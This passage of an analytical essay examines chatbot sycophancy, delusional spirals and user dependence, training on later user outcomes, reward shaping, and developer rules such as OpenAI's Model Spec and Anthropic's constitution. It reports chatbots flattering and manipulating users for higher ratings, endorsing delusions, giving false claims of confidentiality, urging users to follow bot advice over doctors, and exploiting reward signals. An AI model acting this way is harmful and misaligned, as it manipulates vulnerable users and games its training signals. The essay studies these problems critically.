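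To illustrate the loop, they ran 300 simulated conversations in which paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, so the simulations are better evidence of how chatbots adapt than of how people do.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with those of human judges. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. When a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. One participant started out using a chatbot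 to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to ask who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds that later messages will do so too, and this effect fades turn by turn. They estimated the effect separately for four routes:

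| Influence | Strength | Turns until it halves | Average effect across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. After about two turns, the chatbot affected the user more than the user affected it. The largest average effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, an increase of 1.09 in the log-odds, which roughly triples the odds. If a chatbot has told the woman on Monday that her sister is plotting against her, that message may lead it to repeat the idea later, even if she doesn't bring it up again. Training the chatbot to agree with her less would not necessarily prevent this. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad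 reply.

A model that included the chatbot's effect on the user fitted the logs much better than one that left it out. This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, but not that they cause it. A developing manic episode, for example, could drive both sides of a conversation. The labels also record what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. Jared Moore, who led the work on the chat logs, was similarly careful when he told Harrison Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" such spirals (*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, 2026).

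Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their sample of 19 people cannot be used to estimate how often chatbot users become deluded. It also contains no users who stayed well. If chatbots call ordinary users' ideas momentous just as often, the 37.5% does not explain why these people came to harm. The logs can still show that a problem occurs, the order of events, and which safeguards failed to stop it, so developers can use them to decide what to test. A single case of fiction turning into belief is a reason to test conversations that last for weeks.

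### Telling influence from manipulation

A therapist also changes what a patient wants. The man who fears he hit a cyclist begins treatment wanting reassurance, and he will want it less if the treatment succeeds. As Carroll and colleagues point out, beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a therapy chatbot or a teaching assistant. Their mathematics cannot distinguish this kind of influence from what happened to Bob. If exposure sessions replaced the conspiracy theories, the same ratings, −100 for the first session and +100 for each later one, would describe a successful treatment.

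One difference is that the man consents. He knows the sessions will be unpleasant, agrees to them in advance and can stop. The woman only asked a question about a quarrel, and never agreed to become more reliant. But requiring consent to every change of mind would rule out most good conversations, including those with friends, and a sentence in the terms of service would meet the requirement without protecting her. A person can also consent to conflicting things at different times. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. Consent can also be a result of the influence itself, since Bob will gladly consent to more conspiracy theories once he believes them.

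Transparency is a better test for the cases of Bob and the woman. A therapist can explain why withholding reassurance should help, and the treatment can still work. If a chatbot said, "I tell you nobody else understands because users who believe that give me higher ratings," the explanation would probably spoil the effect. Influence that depends on the person not knowing how it works may well be manipulation. But a true explanation can be hard to get. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it may not reflect what produced the reply. A company can disclose what it trained the chatbot to maximise, but it may not know what the chatbot learned. Users may not notice the influence either. In the five-day trial, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations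 increased their personal disclosures faster than the group without personalisation, yet did not rate their conversations as any more intimate.

Later endorsement is the weakest test when used alone, because the influence may have produced the endorsement. The reliant woman gives the chatbot an 8, and Bob is pleased with what he has learned. The test can also wrongly reject good influence, since someone may resent good advice for years. It is more useful if it requires the person to still approve after learning how the change came about. The woman might feel differently about her 8 if she learned that the chatbot had discouraged her from ringing her friends because this raised her ratings. But someone deep in a delusion could take any explanation as further proof of it.

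The three criteria work better together. Exposure therapy can meet all of them, while the replies that foster reliance have only the user's endorsement, which the user might withdraw on learning the facts. Reply B fits the criteria less neatly because the woman never agreed to have her mind changed. But it influences her through a question whose purpose is clear, and she can still answer that her sister would tell the story badly.

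Developers can also use the simulated users for a test that doesn't rely on what anyone says about their own motives. They can give a chatbot the same problem from two users who differ only in how easily they are led, and compare the advice. Some differences would be reasonable, since a good therapist would also speak differently to a timid patient and a confident one, and might urge a dependent patient to see more of her friends. But if the chatbot tells a user who sounds independent to call her sister, and tells one who sounds dependent to trust only the chatbot, it is using the second user's dependence to make her more dependent.

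## Training on outcomes that appear later

Testing for manipulation can stop a bad chatbot from reaching users, but it doesn't train a chatbot to do them good. Anderson and colleagues propose rewarding chatbots for good outcomes after the conversation, such as less regret, progress towards the user's goals and better relationships. If a woman rings her sister in May and is glad in June that she did, some of the credit should go to the chatbot's replies she read in April.

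### Three kinds of signal

Anderson and colleagues describe three signals that developers could train on, which take very different amounts of effort to collect. The easiest to collect are *behavioural markers*, which a rater or another model can score on a single reply. Examples include whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to take another person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. Reply B meets all three, while Reply A meets none because it settles the question at once and endorses the woman's account.

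The two replies would get the same scores if the sister had bullied her for years. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would first have to check that markers like these correlate with better outcomes.

A *value model*, which requires more resources, reads an unfinished conversation and predicts an outcome, such as how the woman will rate her decision from 0 to 100 in a survey three months later. Developers train it on past conversations with known outcomes. On the first night, it might predict 60 after reply A and 58 after reply B, because one reassuring answer does little harm. On the thirtieth night, it might predict 40 after A and 50 after B, if earlier users who kept asking the same question later regretted their decisions. If the woman had described years of bullying, it might predict a higher rating after A throughout.

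The most expensive signal is a comparison of whole *trajectories*, from the first message to the outcome. A user who sees her situation more clearly after three months has had a better trajectory than one who says "I wish I'd seen it sooner". This method doesn't score A and B separately. If the better trajectory contained mostly B, training makes all of its replies more likely, including any that did no good. The two trajectories also come from different women, because the same woman can't experience both.

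### One answer for 400 replies

Suppose the woman has 40 conversations of ten replies each and then answers one survey question. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each of the 400 replies contributed to her answer. A reply on the third night may have changed her mind, or a talk with her husband may have.

The simplest solution is to give every reply equal credit. The standard form of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, does this, according to *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional conversations. If the woman answers 80 and comparable users average 60, all 400 replies get credit for the extra 20 points, even those that set her back. The errors tend to cancel out over many users, because helpful replies appear more often in conversations that end well.

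Training on later outcomes can require a great many users. Suppose survey answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each better reply raises a user's final answer by 0.01 points, so 400 better replies raise it by 4. A trial would need about 390 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference, but about 63 million per group to detect the effect of changing a single reply. Developers can therefore learn that one chatbot serves people better than another long before they can tell which replies made the difference. Training doesn't have to test each reply separately, since similar replies recur across conversations, but it still has to find small effects in very noisy data.

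Some methods assume that later replies matter more. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses conversation length as a reward. In a conversation of N turns, reply n gets γ^(N−n) · N, where γ is a discount factor. If N is 20 and γ is 0.9, the last reply gets 20 and the first gets 2.7. The first reply would get too little credit if it was the one that helped.

### Rewards along the way

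Adding rewards for progress can make learning easier, but the wrong kind of reward changes what the system learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching its goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points forever by going back and forth. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

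Rewarding behavioural markers carries the same risk. If the chatbot earns a point whenever it invites the woman to take her sister's perspective, 40 invitations earn ten times as much as four, even if she is tired of them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer episodes or delay their ending.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced a form of bonus that avoids this, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

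F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, the bicycle loses as much potential going back as it gained going forward. A step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 4, for a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

In a conversation, the potential could be the value model's prediction. Suppose the prediction is 50 at the start, and the woman talks to the chatbot on two nights before answering the survey. Her answer is the real reward, and the potential is zero once she has given it. (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that potentials must be zero at the end of an episode for the method's guarantee to hold.)

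| Replies | Prediction after each night | Survey answer | Reward for each night | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 40 | 40 | −5, −5 | 40 − 40 = 0 | −10 |
| B | 55, 65 | 70 | +5, +10 | 70 − 65 = +5 | +20 |
| A, with wrong predictions | 60, 70 | 40 | +10, +10 | 40 − 70 = −30 | −10 |

The total is always the survey answer minus 50, so B leads A by 30 points, as in the survey, even when the predictions are wrong. Ng and colleagues proved that, in general, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without that reward. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the system the potentials as its initial estimates of value, so good potentials let it start from better estimates.

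According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning without limit because it can steer the system away from the places where it would learn most. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) found that bonuses with the same underlying objective led to very different training results in small navigation tasks.

Shaping also doesn't determine what the survey should ask. Anderson and colleagues say that shaping helps with credit assignment but that developers must still specify the goal. If the survey asked whether the woman planned to renew her subscription, shaping could help the chatbot learn to keep her subscribed.

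The correction in the last row of the table depends on her answering the survey. If she never does, and the developer uses the last prediction, 70, in place of her answer, the reward at the end is 0 instead of −30. The 20 points that the A replies gained from the value model's mistakes then remain, and training optimizes for the model's prediction instead of her answer.

### Return visits as the outcome

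Companies already optimise for one later outcome, whether users come back. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe doing this on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They assigned credit crudely, labelling the last reply or last few replies before a user left as unengaging and all earlier ones as engaging. They then trained a small reward model on such labels and used it to pick the best of four draft replies, without retraining the chatbot.

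They compared three versions of the reward model with no reward model over 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30.3% increase would raise retention from, say, 10% to 13%. The version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so conversation length was a poor guide even to the company's own goal. It is a worse guide to wellbeing, since conversations also ran longer after a chatbot had misrepresented itself as sentient in the chat logs involving delusions that Moore and colleagues studied.

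*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort at Meta, which trained 15 versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbot and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with it.

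The failed version had an unusually high win rate under the reward model, which scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. But in the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team has since tried to keep the win rate of new versions below 65%.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' thumbs-up ratings and whether users would continue the conversation, but found that a chatbot could too easily exploit these signals in reinforcement learning. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final, concrete answer rather than giving it to an early clarifying question, so the model learned to favour long answers over questions. That would count against reply B, which includes a question to the woman. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly goodbyes are common. The team eventually used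 these signals only to help select examples for the chatbot to imitate.

Both teams judged their chatbots by engagement. Their results show that developers can train for an outcome that appears days or weeks later, but not that users benefited.

### Simulated outcomes and simulated people

Another approach is to simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that raters in ordinary RLHF have to guess how things will turn out, and that a chatbot can get a better rating by making them too optimistic. In their method, a second model simulates what the user does next and the result, and the rater sees this before judging the reply. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so false promises don't improve it.

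Researchers trained small Llama models to advise shoppers, using a larger Llama model to simulate the shoppers' ratings and the outcomes. They then tested the trained models with 200 people in a mock shop. Participants needed a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, asked the chatbot about it, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

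| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see almost no difference between the two chatbots. The results are good evidence that rewarding outcomes can work better than rewarding approval, but the purchases were imaginary, the outcome came minutes later, and a list of product features determined who was right.

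No such list exists for the sister. A simulator would have to invent her, probably as a fairly typical sister, and might then reward the chatbot for encouraging contact with a real sister who is dangerous. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because the chatbot's replies can't affect those errors. That seems right, but an honest chatbot can still give bad advice if the simulated sister it was trained on differs from the real one.

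For emotional support, researchers simulate the user's feelings as well. In *EIBench*, the simulator updates the user's relational state and level of negative emotion after each reply, so that training can credit replies individually. *MICA* (2026) adapts a system in which one model plays the user, another guides how the user's psychological state changes, and a third judges each of the chatbot's replies. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) generates several replies to the same message and rewards each by how much it improves the user's emotions compared with the other replies. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward the chatbot's reasoning steps as well as its replies. They warn that reward signals for emotional support are unreliable and that reinforcement can make a chatbot more repetitive.

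*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports that training of this kind raised the success rate from 32.3 to 34.6 over 16 steps. Three professional annotators also preferred the new systems to a simpler one in conversations where GPT-5 played the person seeking help.

But a simulated user doesn't suffer, and her distress falls whenever the simulator lowers a number. The chatbot learns which replies lower that number, and if the simulator was itself trained on approval, reply A may lower it very well. Simulated users let developers practise for crises without endangering anyone, and the mock shop shows that training on simulated outcomes can carry over to real people. To find out whether this also works for emotional support, developers would have to follow up real users. The results described here concern simulated distress,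 imaginary purchases and return visits, so they don't show that training on later outcomes improves anyone's wellbeing.

### What recommender systems learned from surveys

Video and news platforms have faced the same problem for longer. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models it with two kinds of content. "Chocolate" appeals immediately but reduces engagement over time, while "kale" appeals less at first but increases long-term engagement. The platform can't observe users' overall satisfaction, which changes slowly, so a system trained on immediate engagement would serve too much chocolate.

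One remedy is to survey users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites studies in which survey answers reflected users' preferences better than their behaviour did. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than engagement does, and suggest using them to check the engagement measures. A chatbot company could do this now, and if changes that lengthen sessions also lower survey scores, it should rely less on session length.

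*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms had models of survey answers that correlated with long-term retention, though there was no clear public evidence of this. Not every survey worked, and the wording mattered. Because the benefit was retention, this precedent shows that companies will use survey answers when doing so keeps customers, but not what they would do if a survey favoured a chatbot that people needed less.

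### Missing answers, privacy and misleading data

Most users may never answer surveys. The news platform described in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) kept its weekly surveys short, but its unpaid users still rarely engaged with them.

The answers that do come in can also be misleading. Some platforms ask about the last session when the user begins the next one, which leaves out anyone who doesn't return. Suppose 60% of the women who read reply B make peace with their sisters and stop using the chatbot. They would score 80 if asked. The other 40% come back and score 40, while everyone who reads reply A comes back and scores 50. B's true average is 64, but its survey average is 40, so A appears to be better. Developers could reduce this bias by contacting a random sample of users, including those who have left, and paying them to answer. Luettgau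 and colleagues followed up paid volunteers weeks later in their trial, so this kind of follow-up is possible, though people who volunteer for trials may differ from other users.

Privacy is harder to protect. To train a value model, a company must link a record of the woman's most intimate conversations to what happened to her months later, and perhaps to what happened to her sister, who never agreed to it. Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring outcomes could encourage surveillance, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which may affect users' lives without anyone checking how. They call for follow-ups that are opt-in, minimal and designed to protect privacy. The comparison with engagement is fair, but making follow-ups opt-in worsens the problem of missing data.

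They also suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. This order has a privacy advantage, because a company comparing two versions of a chatbot needs to know only which version each respondent used and doesn't have to keep the conversations.

Events in users' lives also affect their answers. The woman may report a terrible month because her father fell ill. If a company randomly assigns users to versions, these events even out on average. They cause more trouble for a value model trained on ordinary records. People in danger are more likely to receive a crisis number and to be doing badly later, so the model could learn that giving out the number predicts a bad outcome. Scoring each reply by how much it changes the model's prediction removes some of this error, because the user's message will already have lowered the prediction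 before the reply.

Even complete and honest answers about later outcomes can mislead, because a chatbot can change how people answer without improving their lives. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chatbots rewarded for making users laugh became extremely supportive and cheerful. Similarly, a chatbot trained to reduce regret might tell a woman every week that she was brave to break with her sister, until she sincerely reported no regret.

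Developers can make this harder by also asking about events, such as whether the sisters have spoken, and by keeping at least one measure out of training. If reported regret falls while that measure gets worse, they should suspect that the chatbot is influencing users' answers. Anderson and colleagues would also put explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation, so that a good survey result couldn't offset either one. Such a limit could rule out the weekly praise before anyone knew how the quarrel would end, if the developer could reliably detect it.

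## Who may decide what is good for the user

A limit on weekly praise would deny the woman something she enjoys, on the ground that it is bad for her. She might answer that she is an adult, that it is her sister, and that nobody asked the company for its opinion. Behind her complaint is an argument for training on satisfaction after all:

1. Withholding what an adult asks for, for that person's own good, is *paternalism*.
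2. Paternalism towards competent adults is wrong.
3. So a chatbot should give people what they want.

This argument holds even if people do not want what is good for them. The woman may be wrong about her sister and still be entitled to run her own life.

### Disagreement and compulsion

The classic defence of the second premise is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may exercise power over an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He thought that people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who would interfere. This applies especially to a chatbot, which has heard only one side of the quarrel.

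But Mill thought a person's own good was an excellent reason to argue or plead with them, though not to compel them. Reply B doesn't compel the woman to do anything, because she can ignore its question, close the app and continue not speaking to her sister.

The first premise also conflates two requests she might make. If she wants help wording a letter and the chatbot refuses because its developers expect her to regret sending it, they are withholding a service for her own good. If she asks whether she was right, she is asking for an assessment. She still receives one if she dislikes the answer, and she has no right to agreement.

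A comforting falsehood fits the definition of paternalism better than reply B does. If developers train a chatbot to spare her an upsetting truth by telling her she was right, they have decided, for her own good, what she may know. OpenAI (2025) forbids such lies by default in the *Model Spec*, its public document on how its models should behave. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rules because the model is lying to reduce the user's anxiety.

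### Impaired judgement

Mill's principle covers only people who are capable of deciding for themselves. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg used this limit to distinguish two kinds of paternalism. *Hard paternalism* protects competent adults even from harmful choices that are fully voluntary. *Soft paternalism* allows interference only when a choice is substantially involuntary, for example because of ignorance or a disturbed state of mind, or when someone needs time to find out whether it is. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. Mill had similarly allowed pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river.

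OpenAI gives an example in which a user may be manic. After two nights without sleep, the user feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. It does not search for flights. If the user is well, they lose a few minutes and can search elsewhere.

Suppose the delay lowers a healthy user's welfare by 1 unit and spares a manic user a loss of 50. The delay then does more good than harm if more than 1 in 51 people who send such messages are manic. But a similar calculation could justify refusing to help a healthy adult plan a dangerous climb, which is hard paternalism. A soft paternalist needs a further reason for the delay, which is that the wish to fly may be a symptom of illness.

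Mill's principle does not apply to children, and OpenAI has separate principles for users under 18. In Clark's test, bots approved of a depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her room, and respect for a competent adult's decision does not justify that approval. A chatbot may not have the user's age, however, and erring on the side of caution will mean treating some adults as children.

Someone who wants to stop taking medication is a harder case. A competent adult may refuse treatment and might have good reasons, such as side effects. But stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, so a chatbot that refused to discuss it could make stopping more dangerous. Respecting the choice includes giving the person accurate information and explaining why a prescriber should supervise any reduction in dose.

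In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) talked to five popular "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbots for one another. The bots at first discouraged the test user from stopping medication abruptly. As the conversations went on, two of them came to support tapering off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personal plans for it. One of the two urged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's.

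This test by two consumer organisations was small, but it shows why deferring to users does not always respect their autonomy. All five bots also claimed that the conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data. People cannot make an informed choice between a doctor and a chatbot when the chatbot gives them false information about itself.

The woman asking about her sister is tired and upset, but she is competent. If distress were enough to take away the right to decide, hardly anyone would be entitled to decide what to do about a family quarrel. Soft paternalism therefore gives a developer little reason to override her and a better reason to inform her, since she may mistake the chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion.

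### No neutral starting point

Even if both premises were true, they would not show that developers should train on satisfaction. The woman ticked "frank advice" one afternoon and clicked on reply A that night, and a company that trains on the click overrides what she told it she wanted.

The chatbot must also reply before she has expressed any wish. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, made the same point about cafeterias. Somebody has to decide which food comes first in the line, and people tend to take more of it. A chatbot influences the woman whether it agrees by default or asks a question.

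Some defaults are more acceptable than others. Users can more easily reject a default that they can see and change, and a slight bias towards agreement is hard to see.

The argument from paternalism identifies a real danger in how much power developers have. A friend who assumes that families should always reconcile may give bad advice to a few people. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, according to Hengesbach and Winters, so the same assumption in its training could affect a great many families. This is a good reason to limit what developers do for users' own good, but it does not justify training on approval, because a bias towards agreement would spread just as widely.

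### What developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents that describe how their models should treat users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company wants models to follow a hierarchy of instructions rather than obey only those that OpenAI considers good for society. Otherwise, OpenAI would be making moral judgements at a very broad level. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement and describes the values that should inform it.

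| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | By default, the model should act as a firm sounding board and tell no white lies | The model should not flatter people or tell white lies |
| Reliance | The model may not engage in a relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ties | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |
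| Autonomy | The model may push back, but should respect the user's final decision | The model should usually favour autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user |
| Long-term interest | The model should help with the user's long-term goals but not pursue goals the user has not set | The model should give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate wishes |

Anthropic's standard for reliance is a form of informed preference, so developers have no record to check it against.

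OpenAI instead ranks its rules by who can change them. *Root* rules bind everyone. The next level contains rules that only OpenAI can change, followed by rules that a business building on the model can change, and then *user-level* defaults, which a user can switch off with an explicit request. Guidelines are at the bottom, and hints in the context can override them. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many rules as possible at the bottom, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

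The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, so the woman can write "Just take my side tonight" and the model may generally do so. Sounding as if she hopes for agreement is not enough. The rule about human ties is at root level, so she cannot switch it off. The model can side with her in the quarrel, but it may not encourage her to give up on people in general.

This is close to what follows from Feinberg's distinction, because she knows that she has asked for partiality. One weakness is that when two instructions have the same authority, the later one prevails. If she asks for frankness at noon and for loyalty at one in the morning in the same conversation, the model should follow the request for loyalty.

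The Model Spec also forbids the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis. Yet a rule that protects users' relationships with other people does steer them. It may be a good rule, and OpenAI states it openly, but it reflects a view about what makes a good life.

In an August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. The woman's nightly visits would count as success by that second measure. In its 2026 account, OpenAI repeats a commitment to optimise for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which still requires somebody to decide which of her evenings were beneficial.

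At present, mostly OpenAI's own staff decide what is good for its users. OpenAI reports that dozens of employees have contributed text to the Model Spec and that anyone at the company can propose changes. In early 2025, it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 members of the public gave their views, but acknowledged that the studies were not yet broadly representative. Joanne Jang of OpenAI accepted at the time that no single set of standards would suit everyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

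### From a text to a training signal

Publishing a rule does not change a model. Developers have to turn the text into rewards, and one way is to have another model do the rating. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind in 2022 under the name *constitutional AI*. Its reinforcement learning stage works roughly as follows:

1. The chatbot writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A second model, the grader, receives the prompt, both replies and a principle from the text, and picks the reply that fits the principle better.
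3. Developers treat the grader's choices as preference labels and continue as in ordinary RLHF. The finished chatbot can then follow the principles without having the text in front of it.

In a related method called *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI trains models to reason about the relevant rules before they answer. The company says such techniques help but are not a complete solution.

The result can depend on which principle the grader receives. Suppose the grader picks reply B 90% of the time when the principle concerns sycophancy, but only 40% of the time when it concerns respect for the user's decisions. If developers use each principle for half of the comparisons, B wins 65% of them. With β at 0.5 and a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the trained chatbot writes B 78% of the time. If developers instead use the sycophancy principle for 80% of the comparisons, without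 changing the published text, B wins 80% and the trained chatbot writes it 94% of the time.

Examples narrow the grader's task, and two in the Model Spec resemble the woman's case. In the first, a user feels like not talking to any friends anymore because they never understand. The approved reply sympathises, warns that this could be lonelier in the long run, and asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel. In the second, a user asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when things started to change.

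Reply B has much in common with both. But the woman has cut off one relative, not all her friends, and she is asking about something she has already done. If her sister has bullied her for years, a neutral reply may sound like doubt. "You were right to protect yourself" could be an honest answer to the evidence. The amount of evidence she must give for that answer to count as honest depends on the grader's own training, which may have included human approval.

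Repetition is another gap, because OpenAI writes its examples as short exchanges that make a distinction clear and does not try to simulate whole conversations. A grader that sees only one exchange would give reply A the same score on the first night and the thirtieth. The chatbot may also lack the history, because ChatGPT drops older parts of a conversation that grows too long.

Written rules still have an advantage over bare preference labels, which don't show why a contractor picked one reply over another. When a grader picks a reply under a stated principle, an outsider can read the principle and dispute its wording or application.

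### Whether models follow the text

OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw in April 2025. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, concludes that significant gaps remain between what developers promise and what their models do, and cites that update as an example.

OpenAI gives several reasons why a model's behaviour can differ from the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour the company expects its models to reach within about three months, so training can lag behind the text. Training can also accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, miss rare situations, or produce the right replies for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere.

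The company has published its own set of test scenarios that covers as many of the rules as possible, and it reports that newer models comply better. It acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. Tests like these can show whether a model asks the woman a question instead of giving a verdict, but not whether the question helped her.

Some companies do not enforce their own rules. Character.AI's terms forbid users from creating bots that give medical advice, but Hengesbach and Winters easily found such bots.

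The law sets minimum requirements rather than an objective. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors to take breaks. A general chatbot that sent the woman reply A every night could meet all of these requirements. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional, although professionals may use AI for supporting tasks. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. The Chinese draft of December 2025 came closer to regulating objectives, because it barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.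 But developers could still choose among the objectives it did not ban.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Users have occasionally protested when a company changed their chatbot. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users objected, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

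A defender of satisfaction can point out that these people knew both models and had a settled preference, formed over months of using GPT-4o rather than on impulse. The warmth they missed may have been a real part of their lives, and the company took it away without asking them. The figure of 0.1% also understates their number. The same share of 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people, and by then only paying customers could select the model.

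If the model had made people dependent on it, we would also expect them to protest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of friendlier chatbots grew sadder about parting from them without becoming emotionally healthier. Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, would also protest if someone took his theories away. And people whom GPT-4o had flattered into a bad decision had little reason to campaign about its removal, so we can't tell from the protests how many of them there were.

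Both accounts could be true of different users, or of the same user. To find out which applies, researchers would have to follow people after the removal and see whether, months later, they were worse off or relieved. They could also offer them a model that was equally warm but endorsed less of what they said. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after the protests and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If that is right, the company could satisfy part of the demand without bringing back the flattery. Anderson and colleagues observe that users complained both when ChatGPT was too affirming and when it later turned cold, which suggests many people dislike both.

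Even on the less flattering interpretation, the sudden removal was a poor way to help anyone. A therapist who thought a patient had become too dependent would plan the ending with the patient. A company that has encouraged an attachment owes users at least some notice before ending it.

### Letting users choose a role

Anderson and colleagues would rather have users decide in advance how much challenge they want. They propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode designed for long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose among three roles. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them when it matters.

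If the woman asked for help with a final letter to her sister, the concierge would draft it. The collaborator might ask what she hoped the letter would achieve. The coach might point out that she has asked about the quarrel every night for a month and that the answers do not seem to settle it. Whenever the chatbot pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or change its role.

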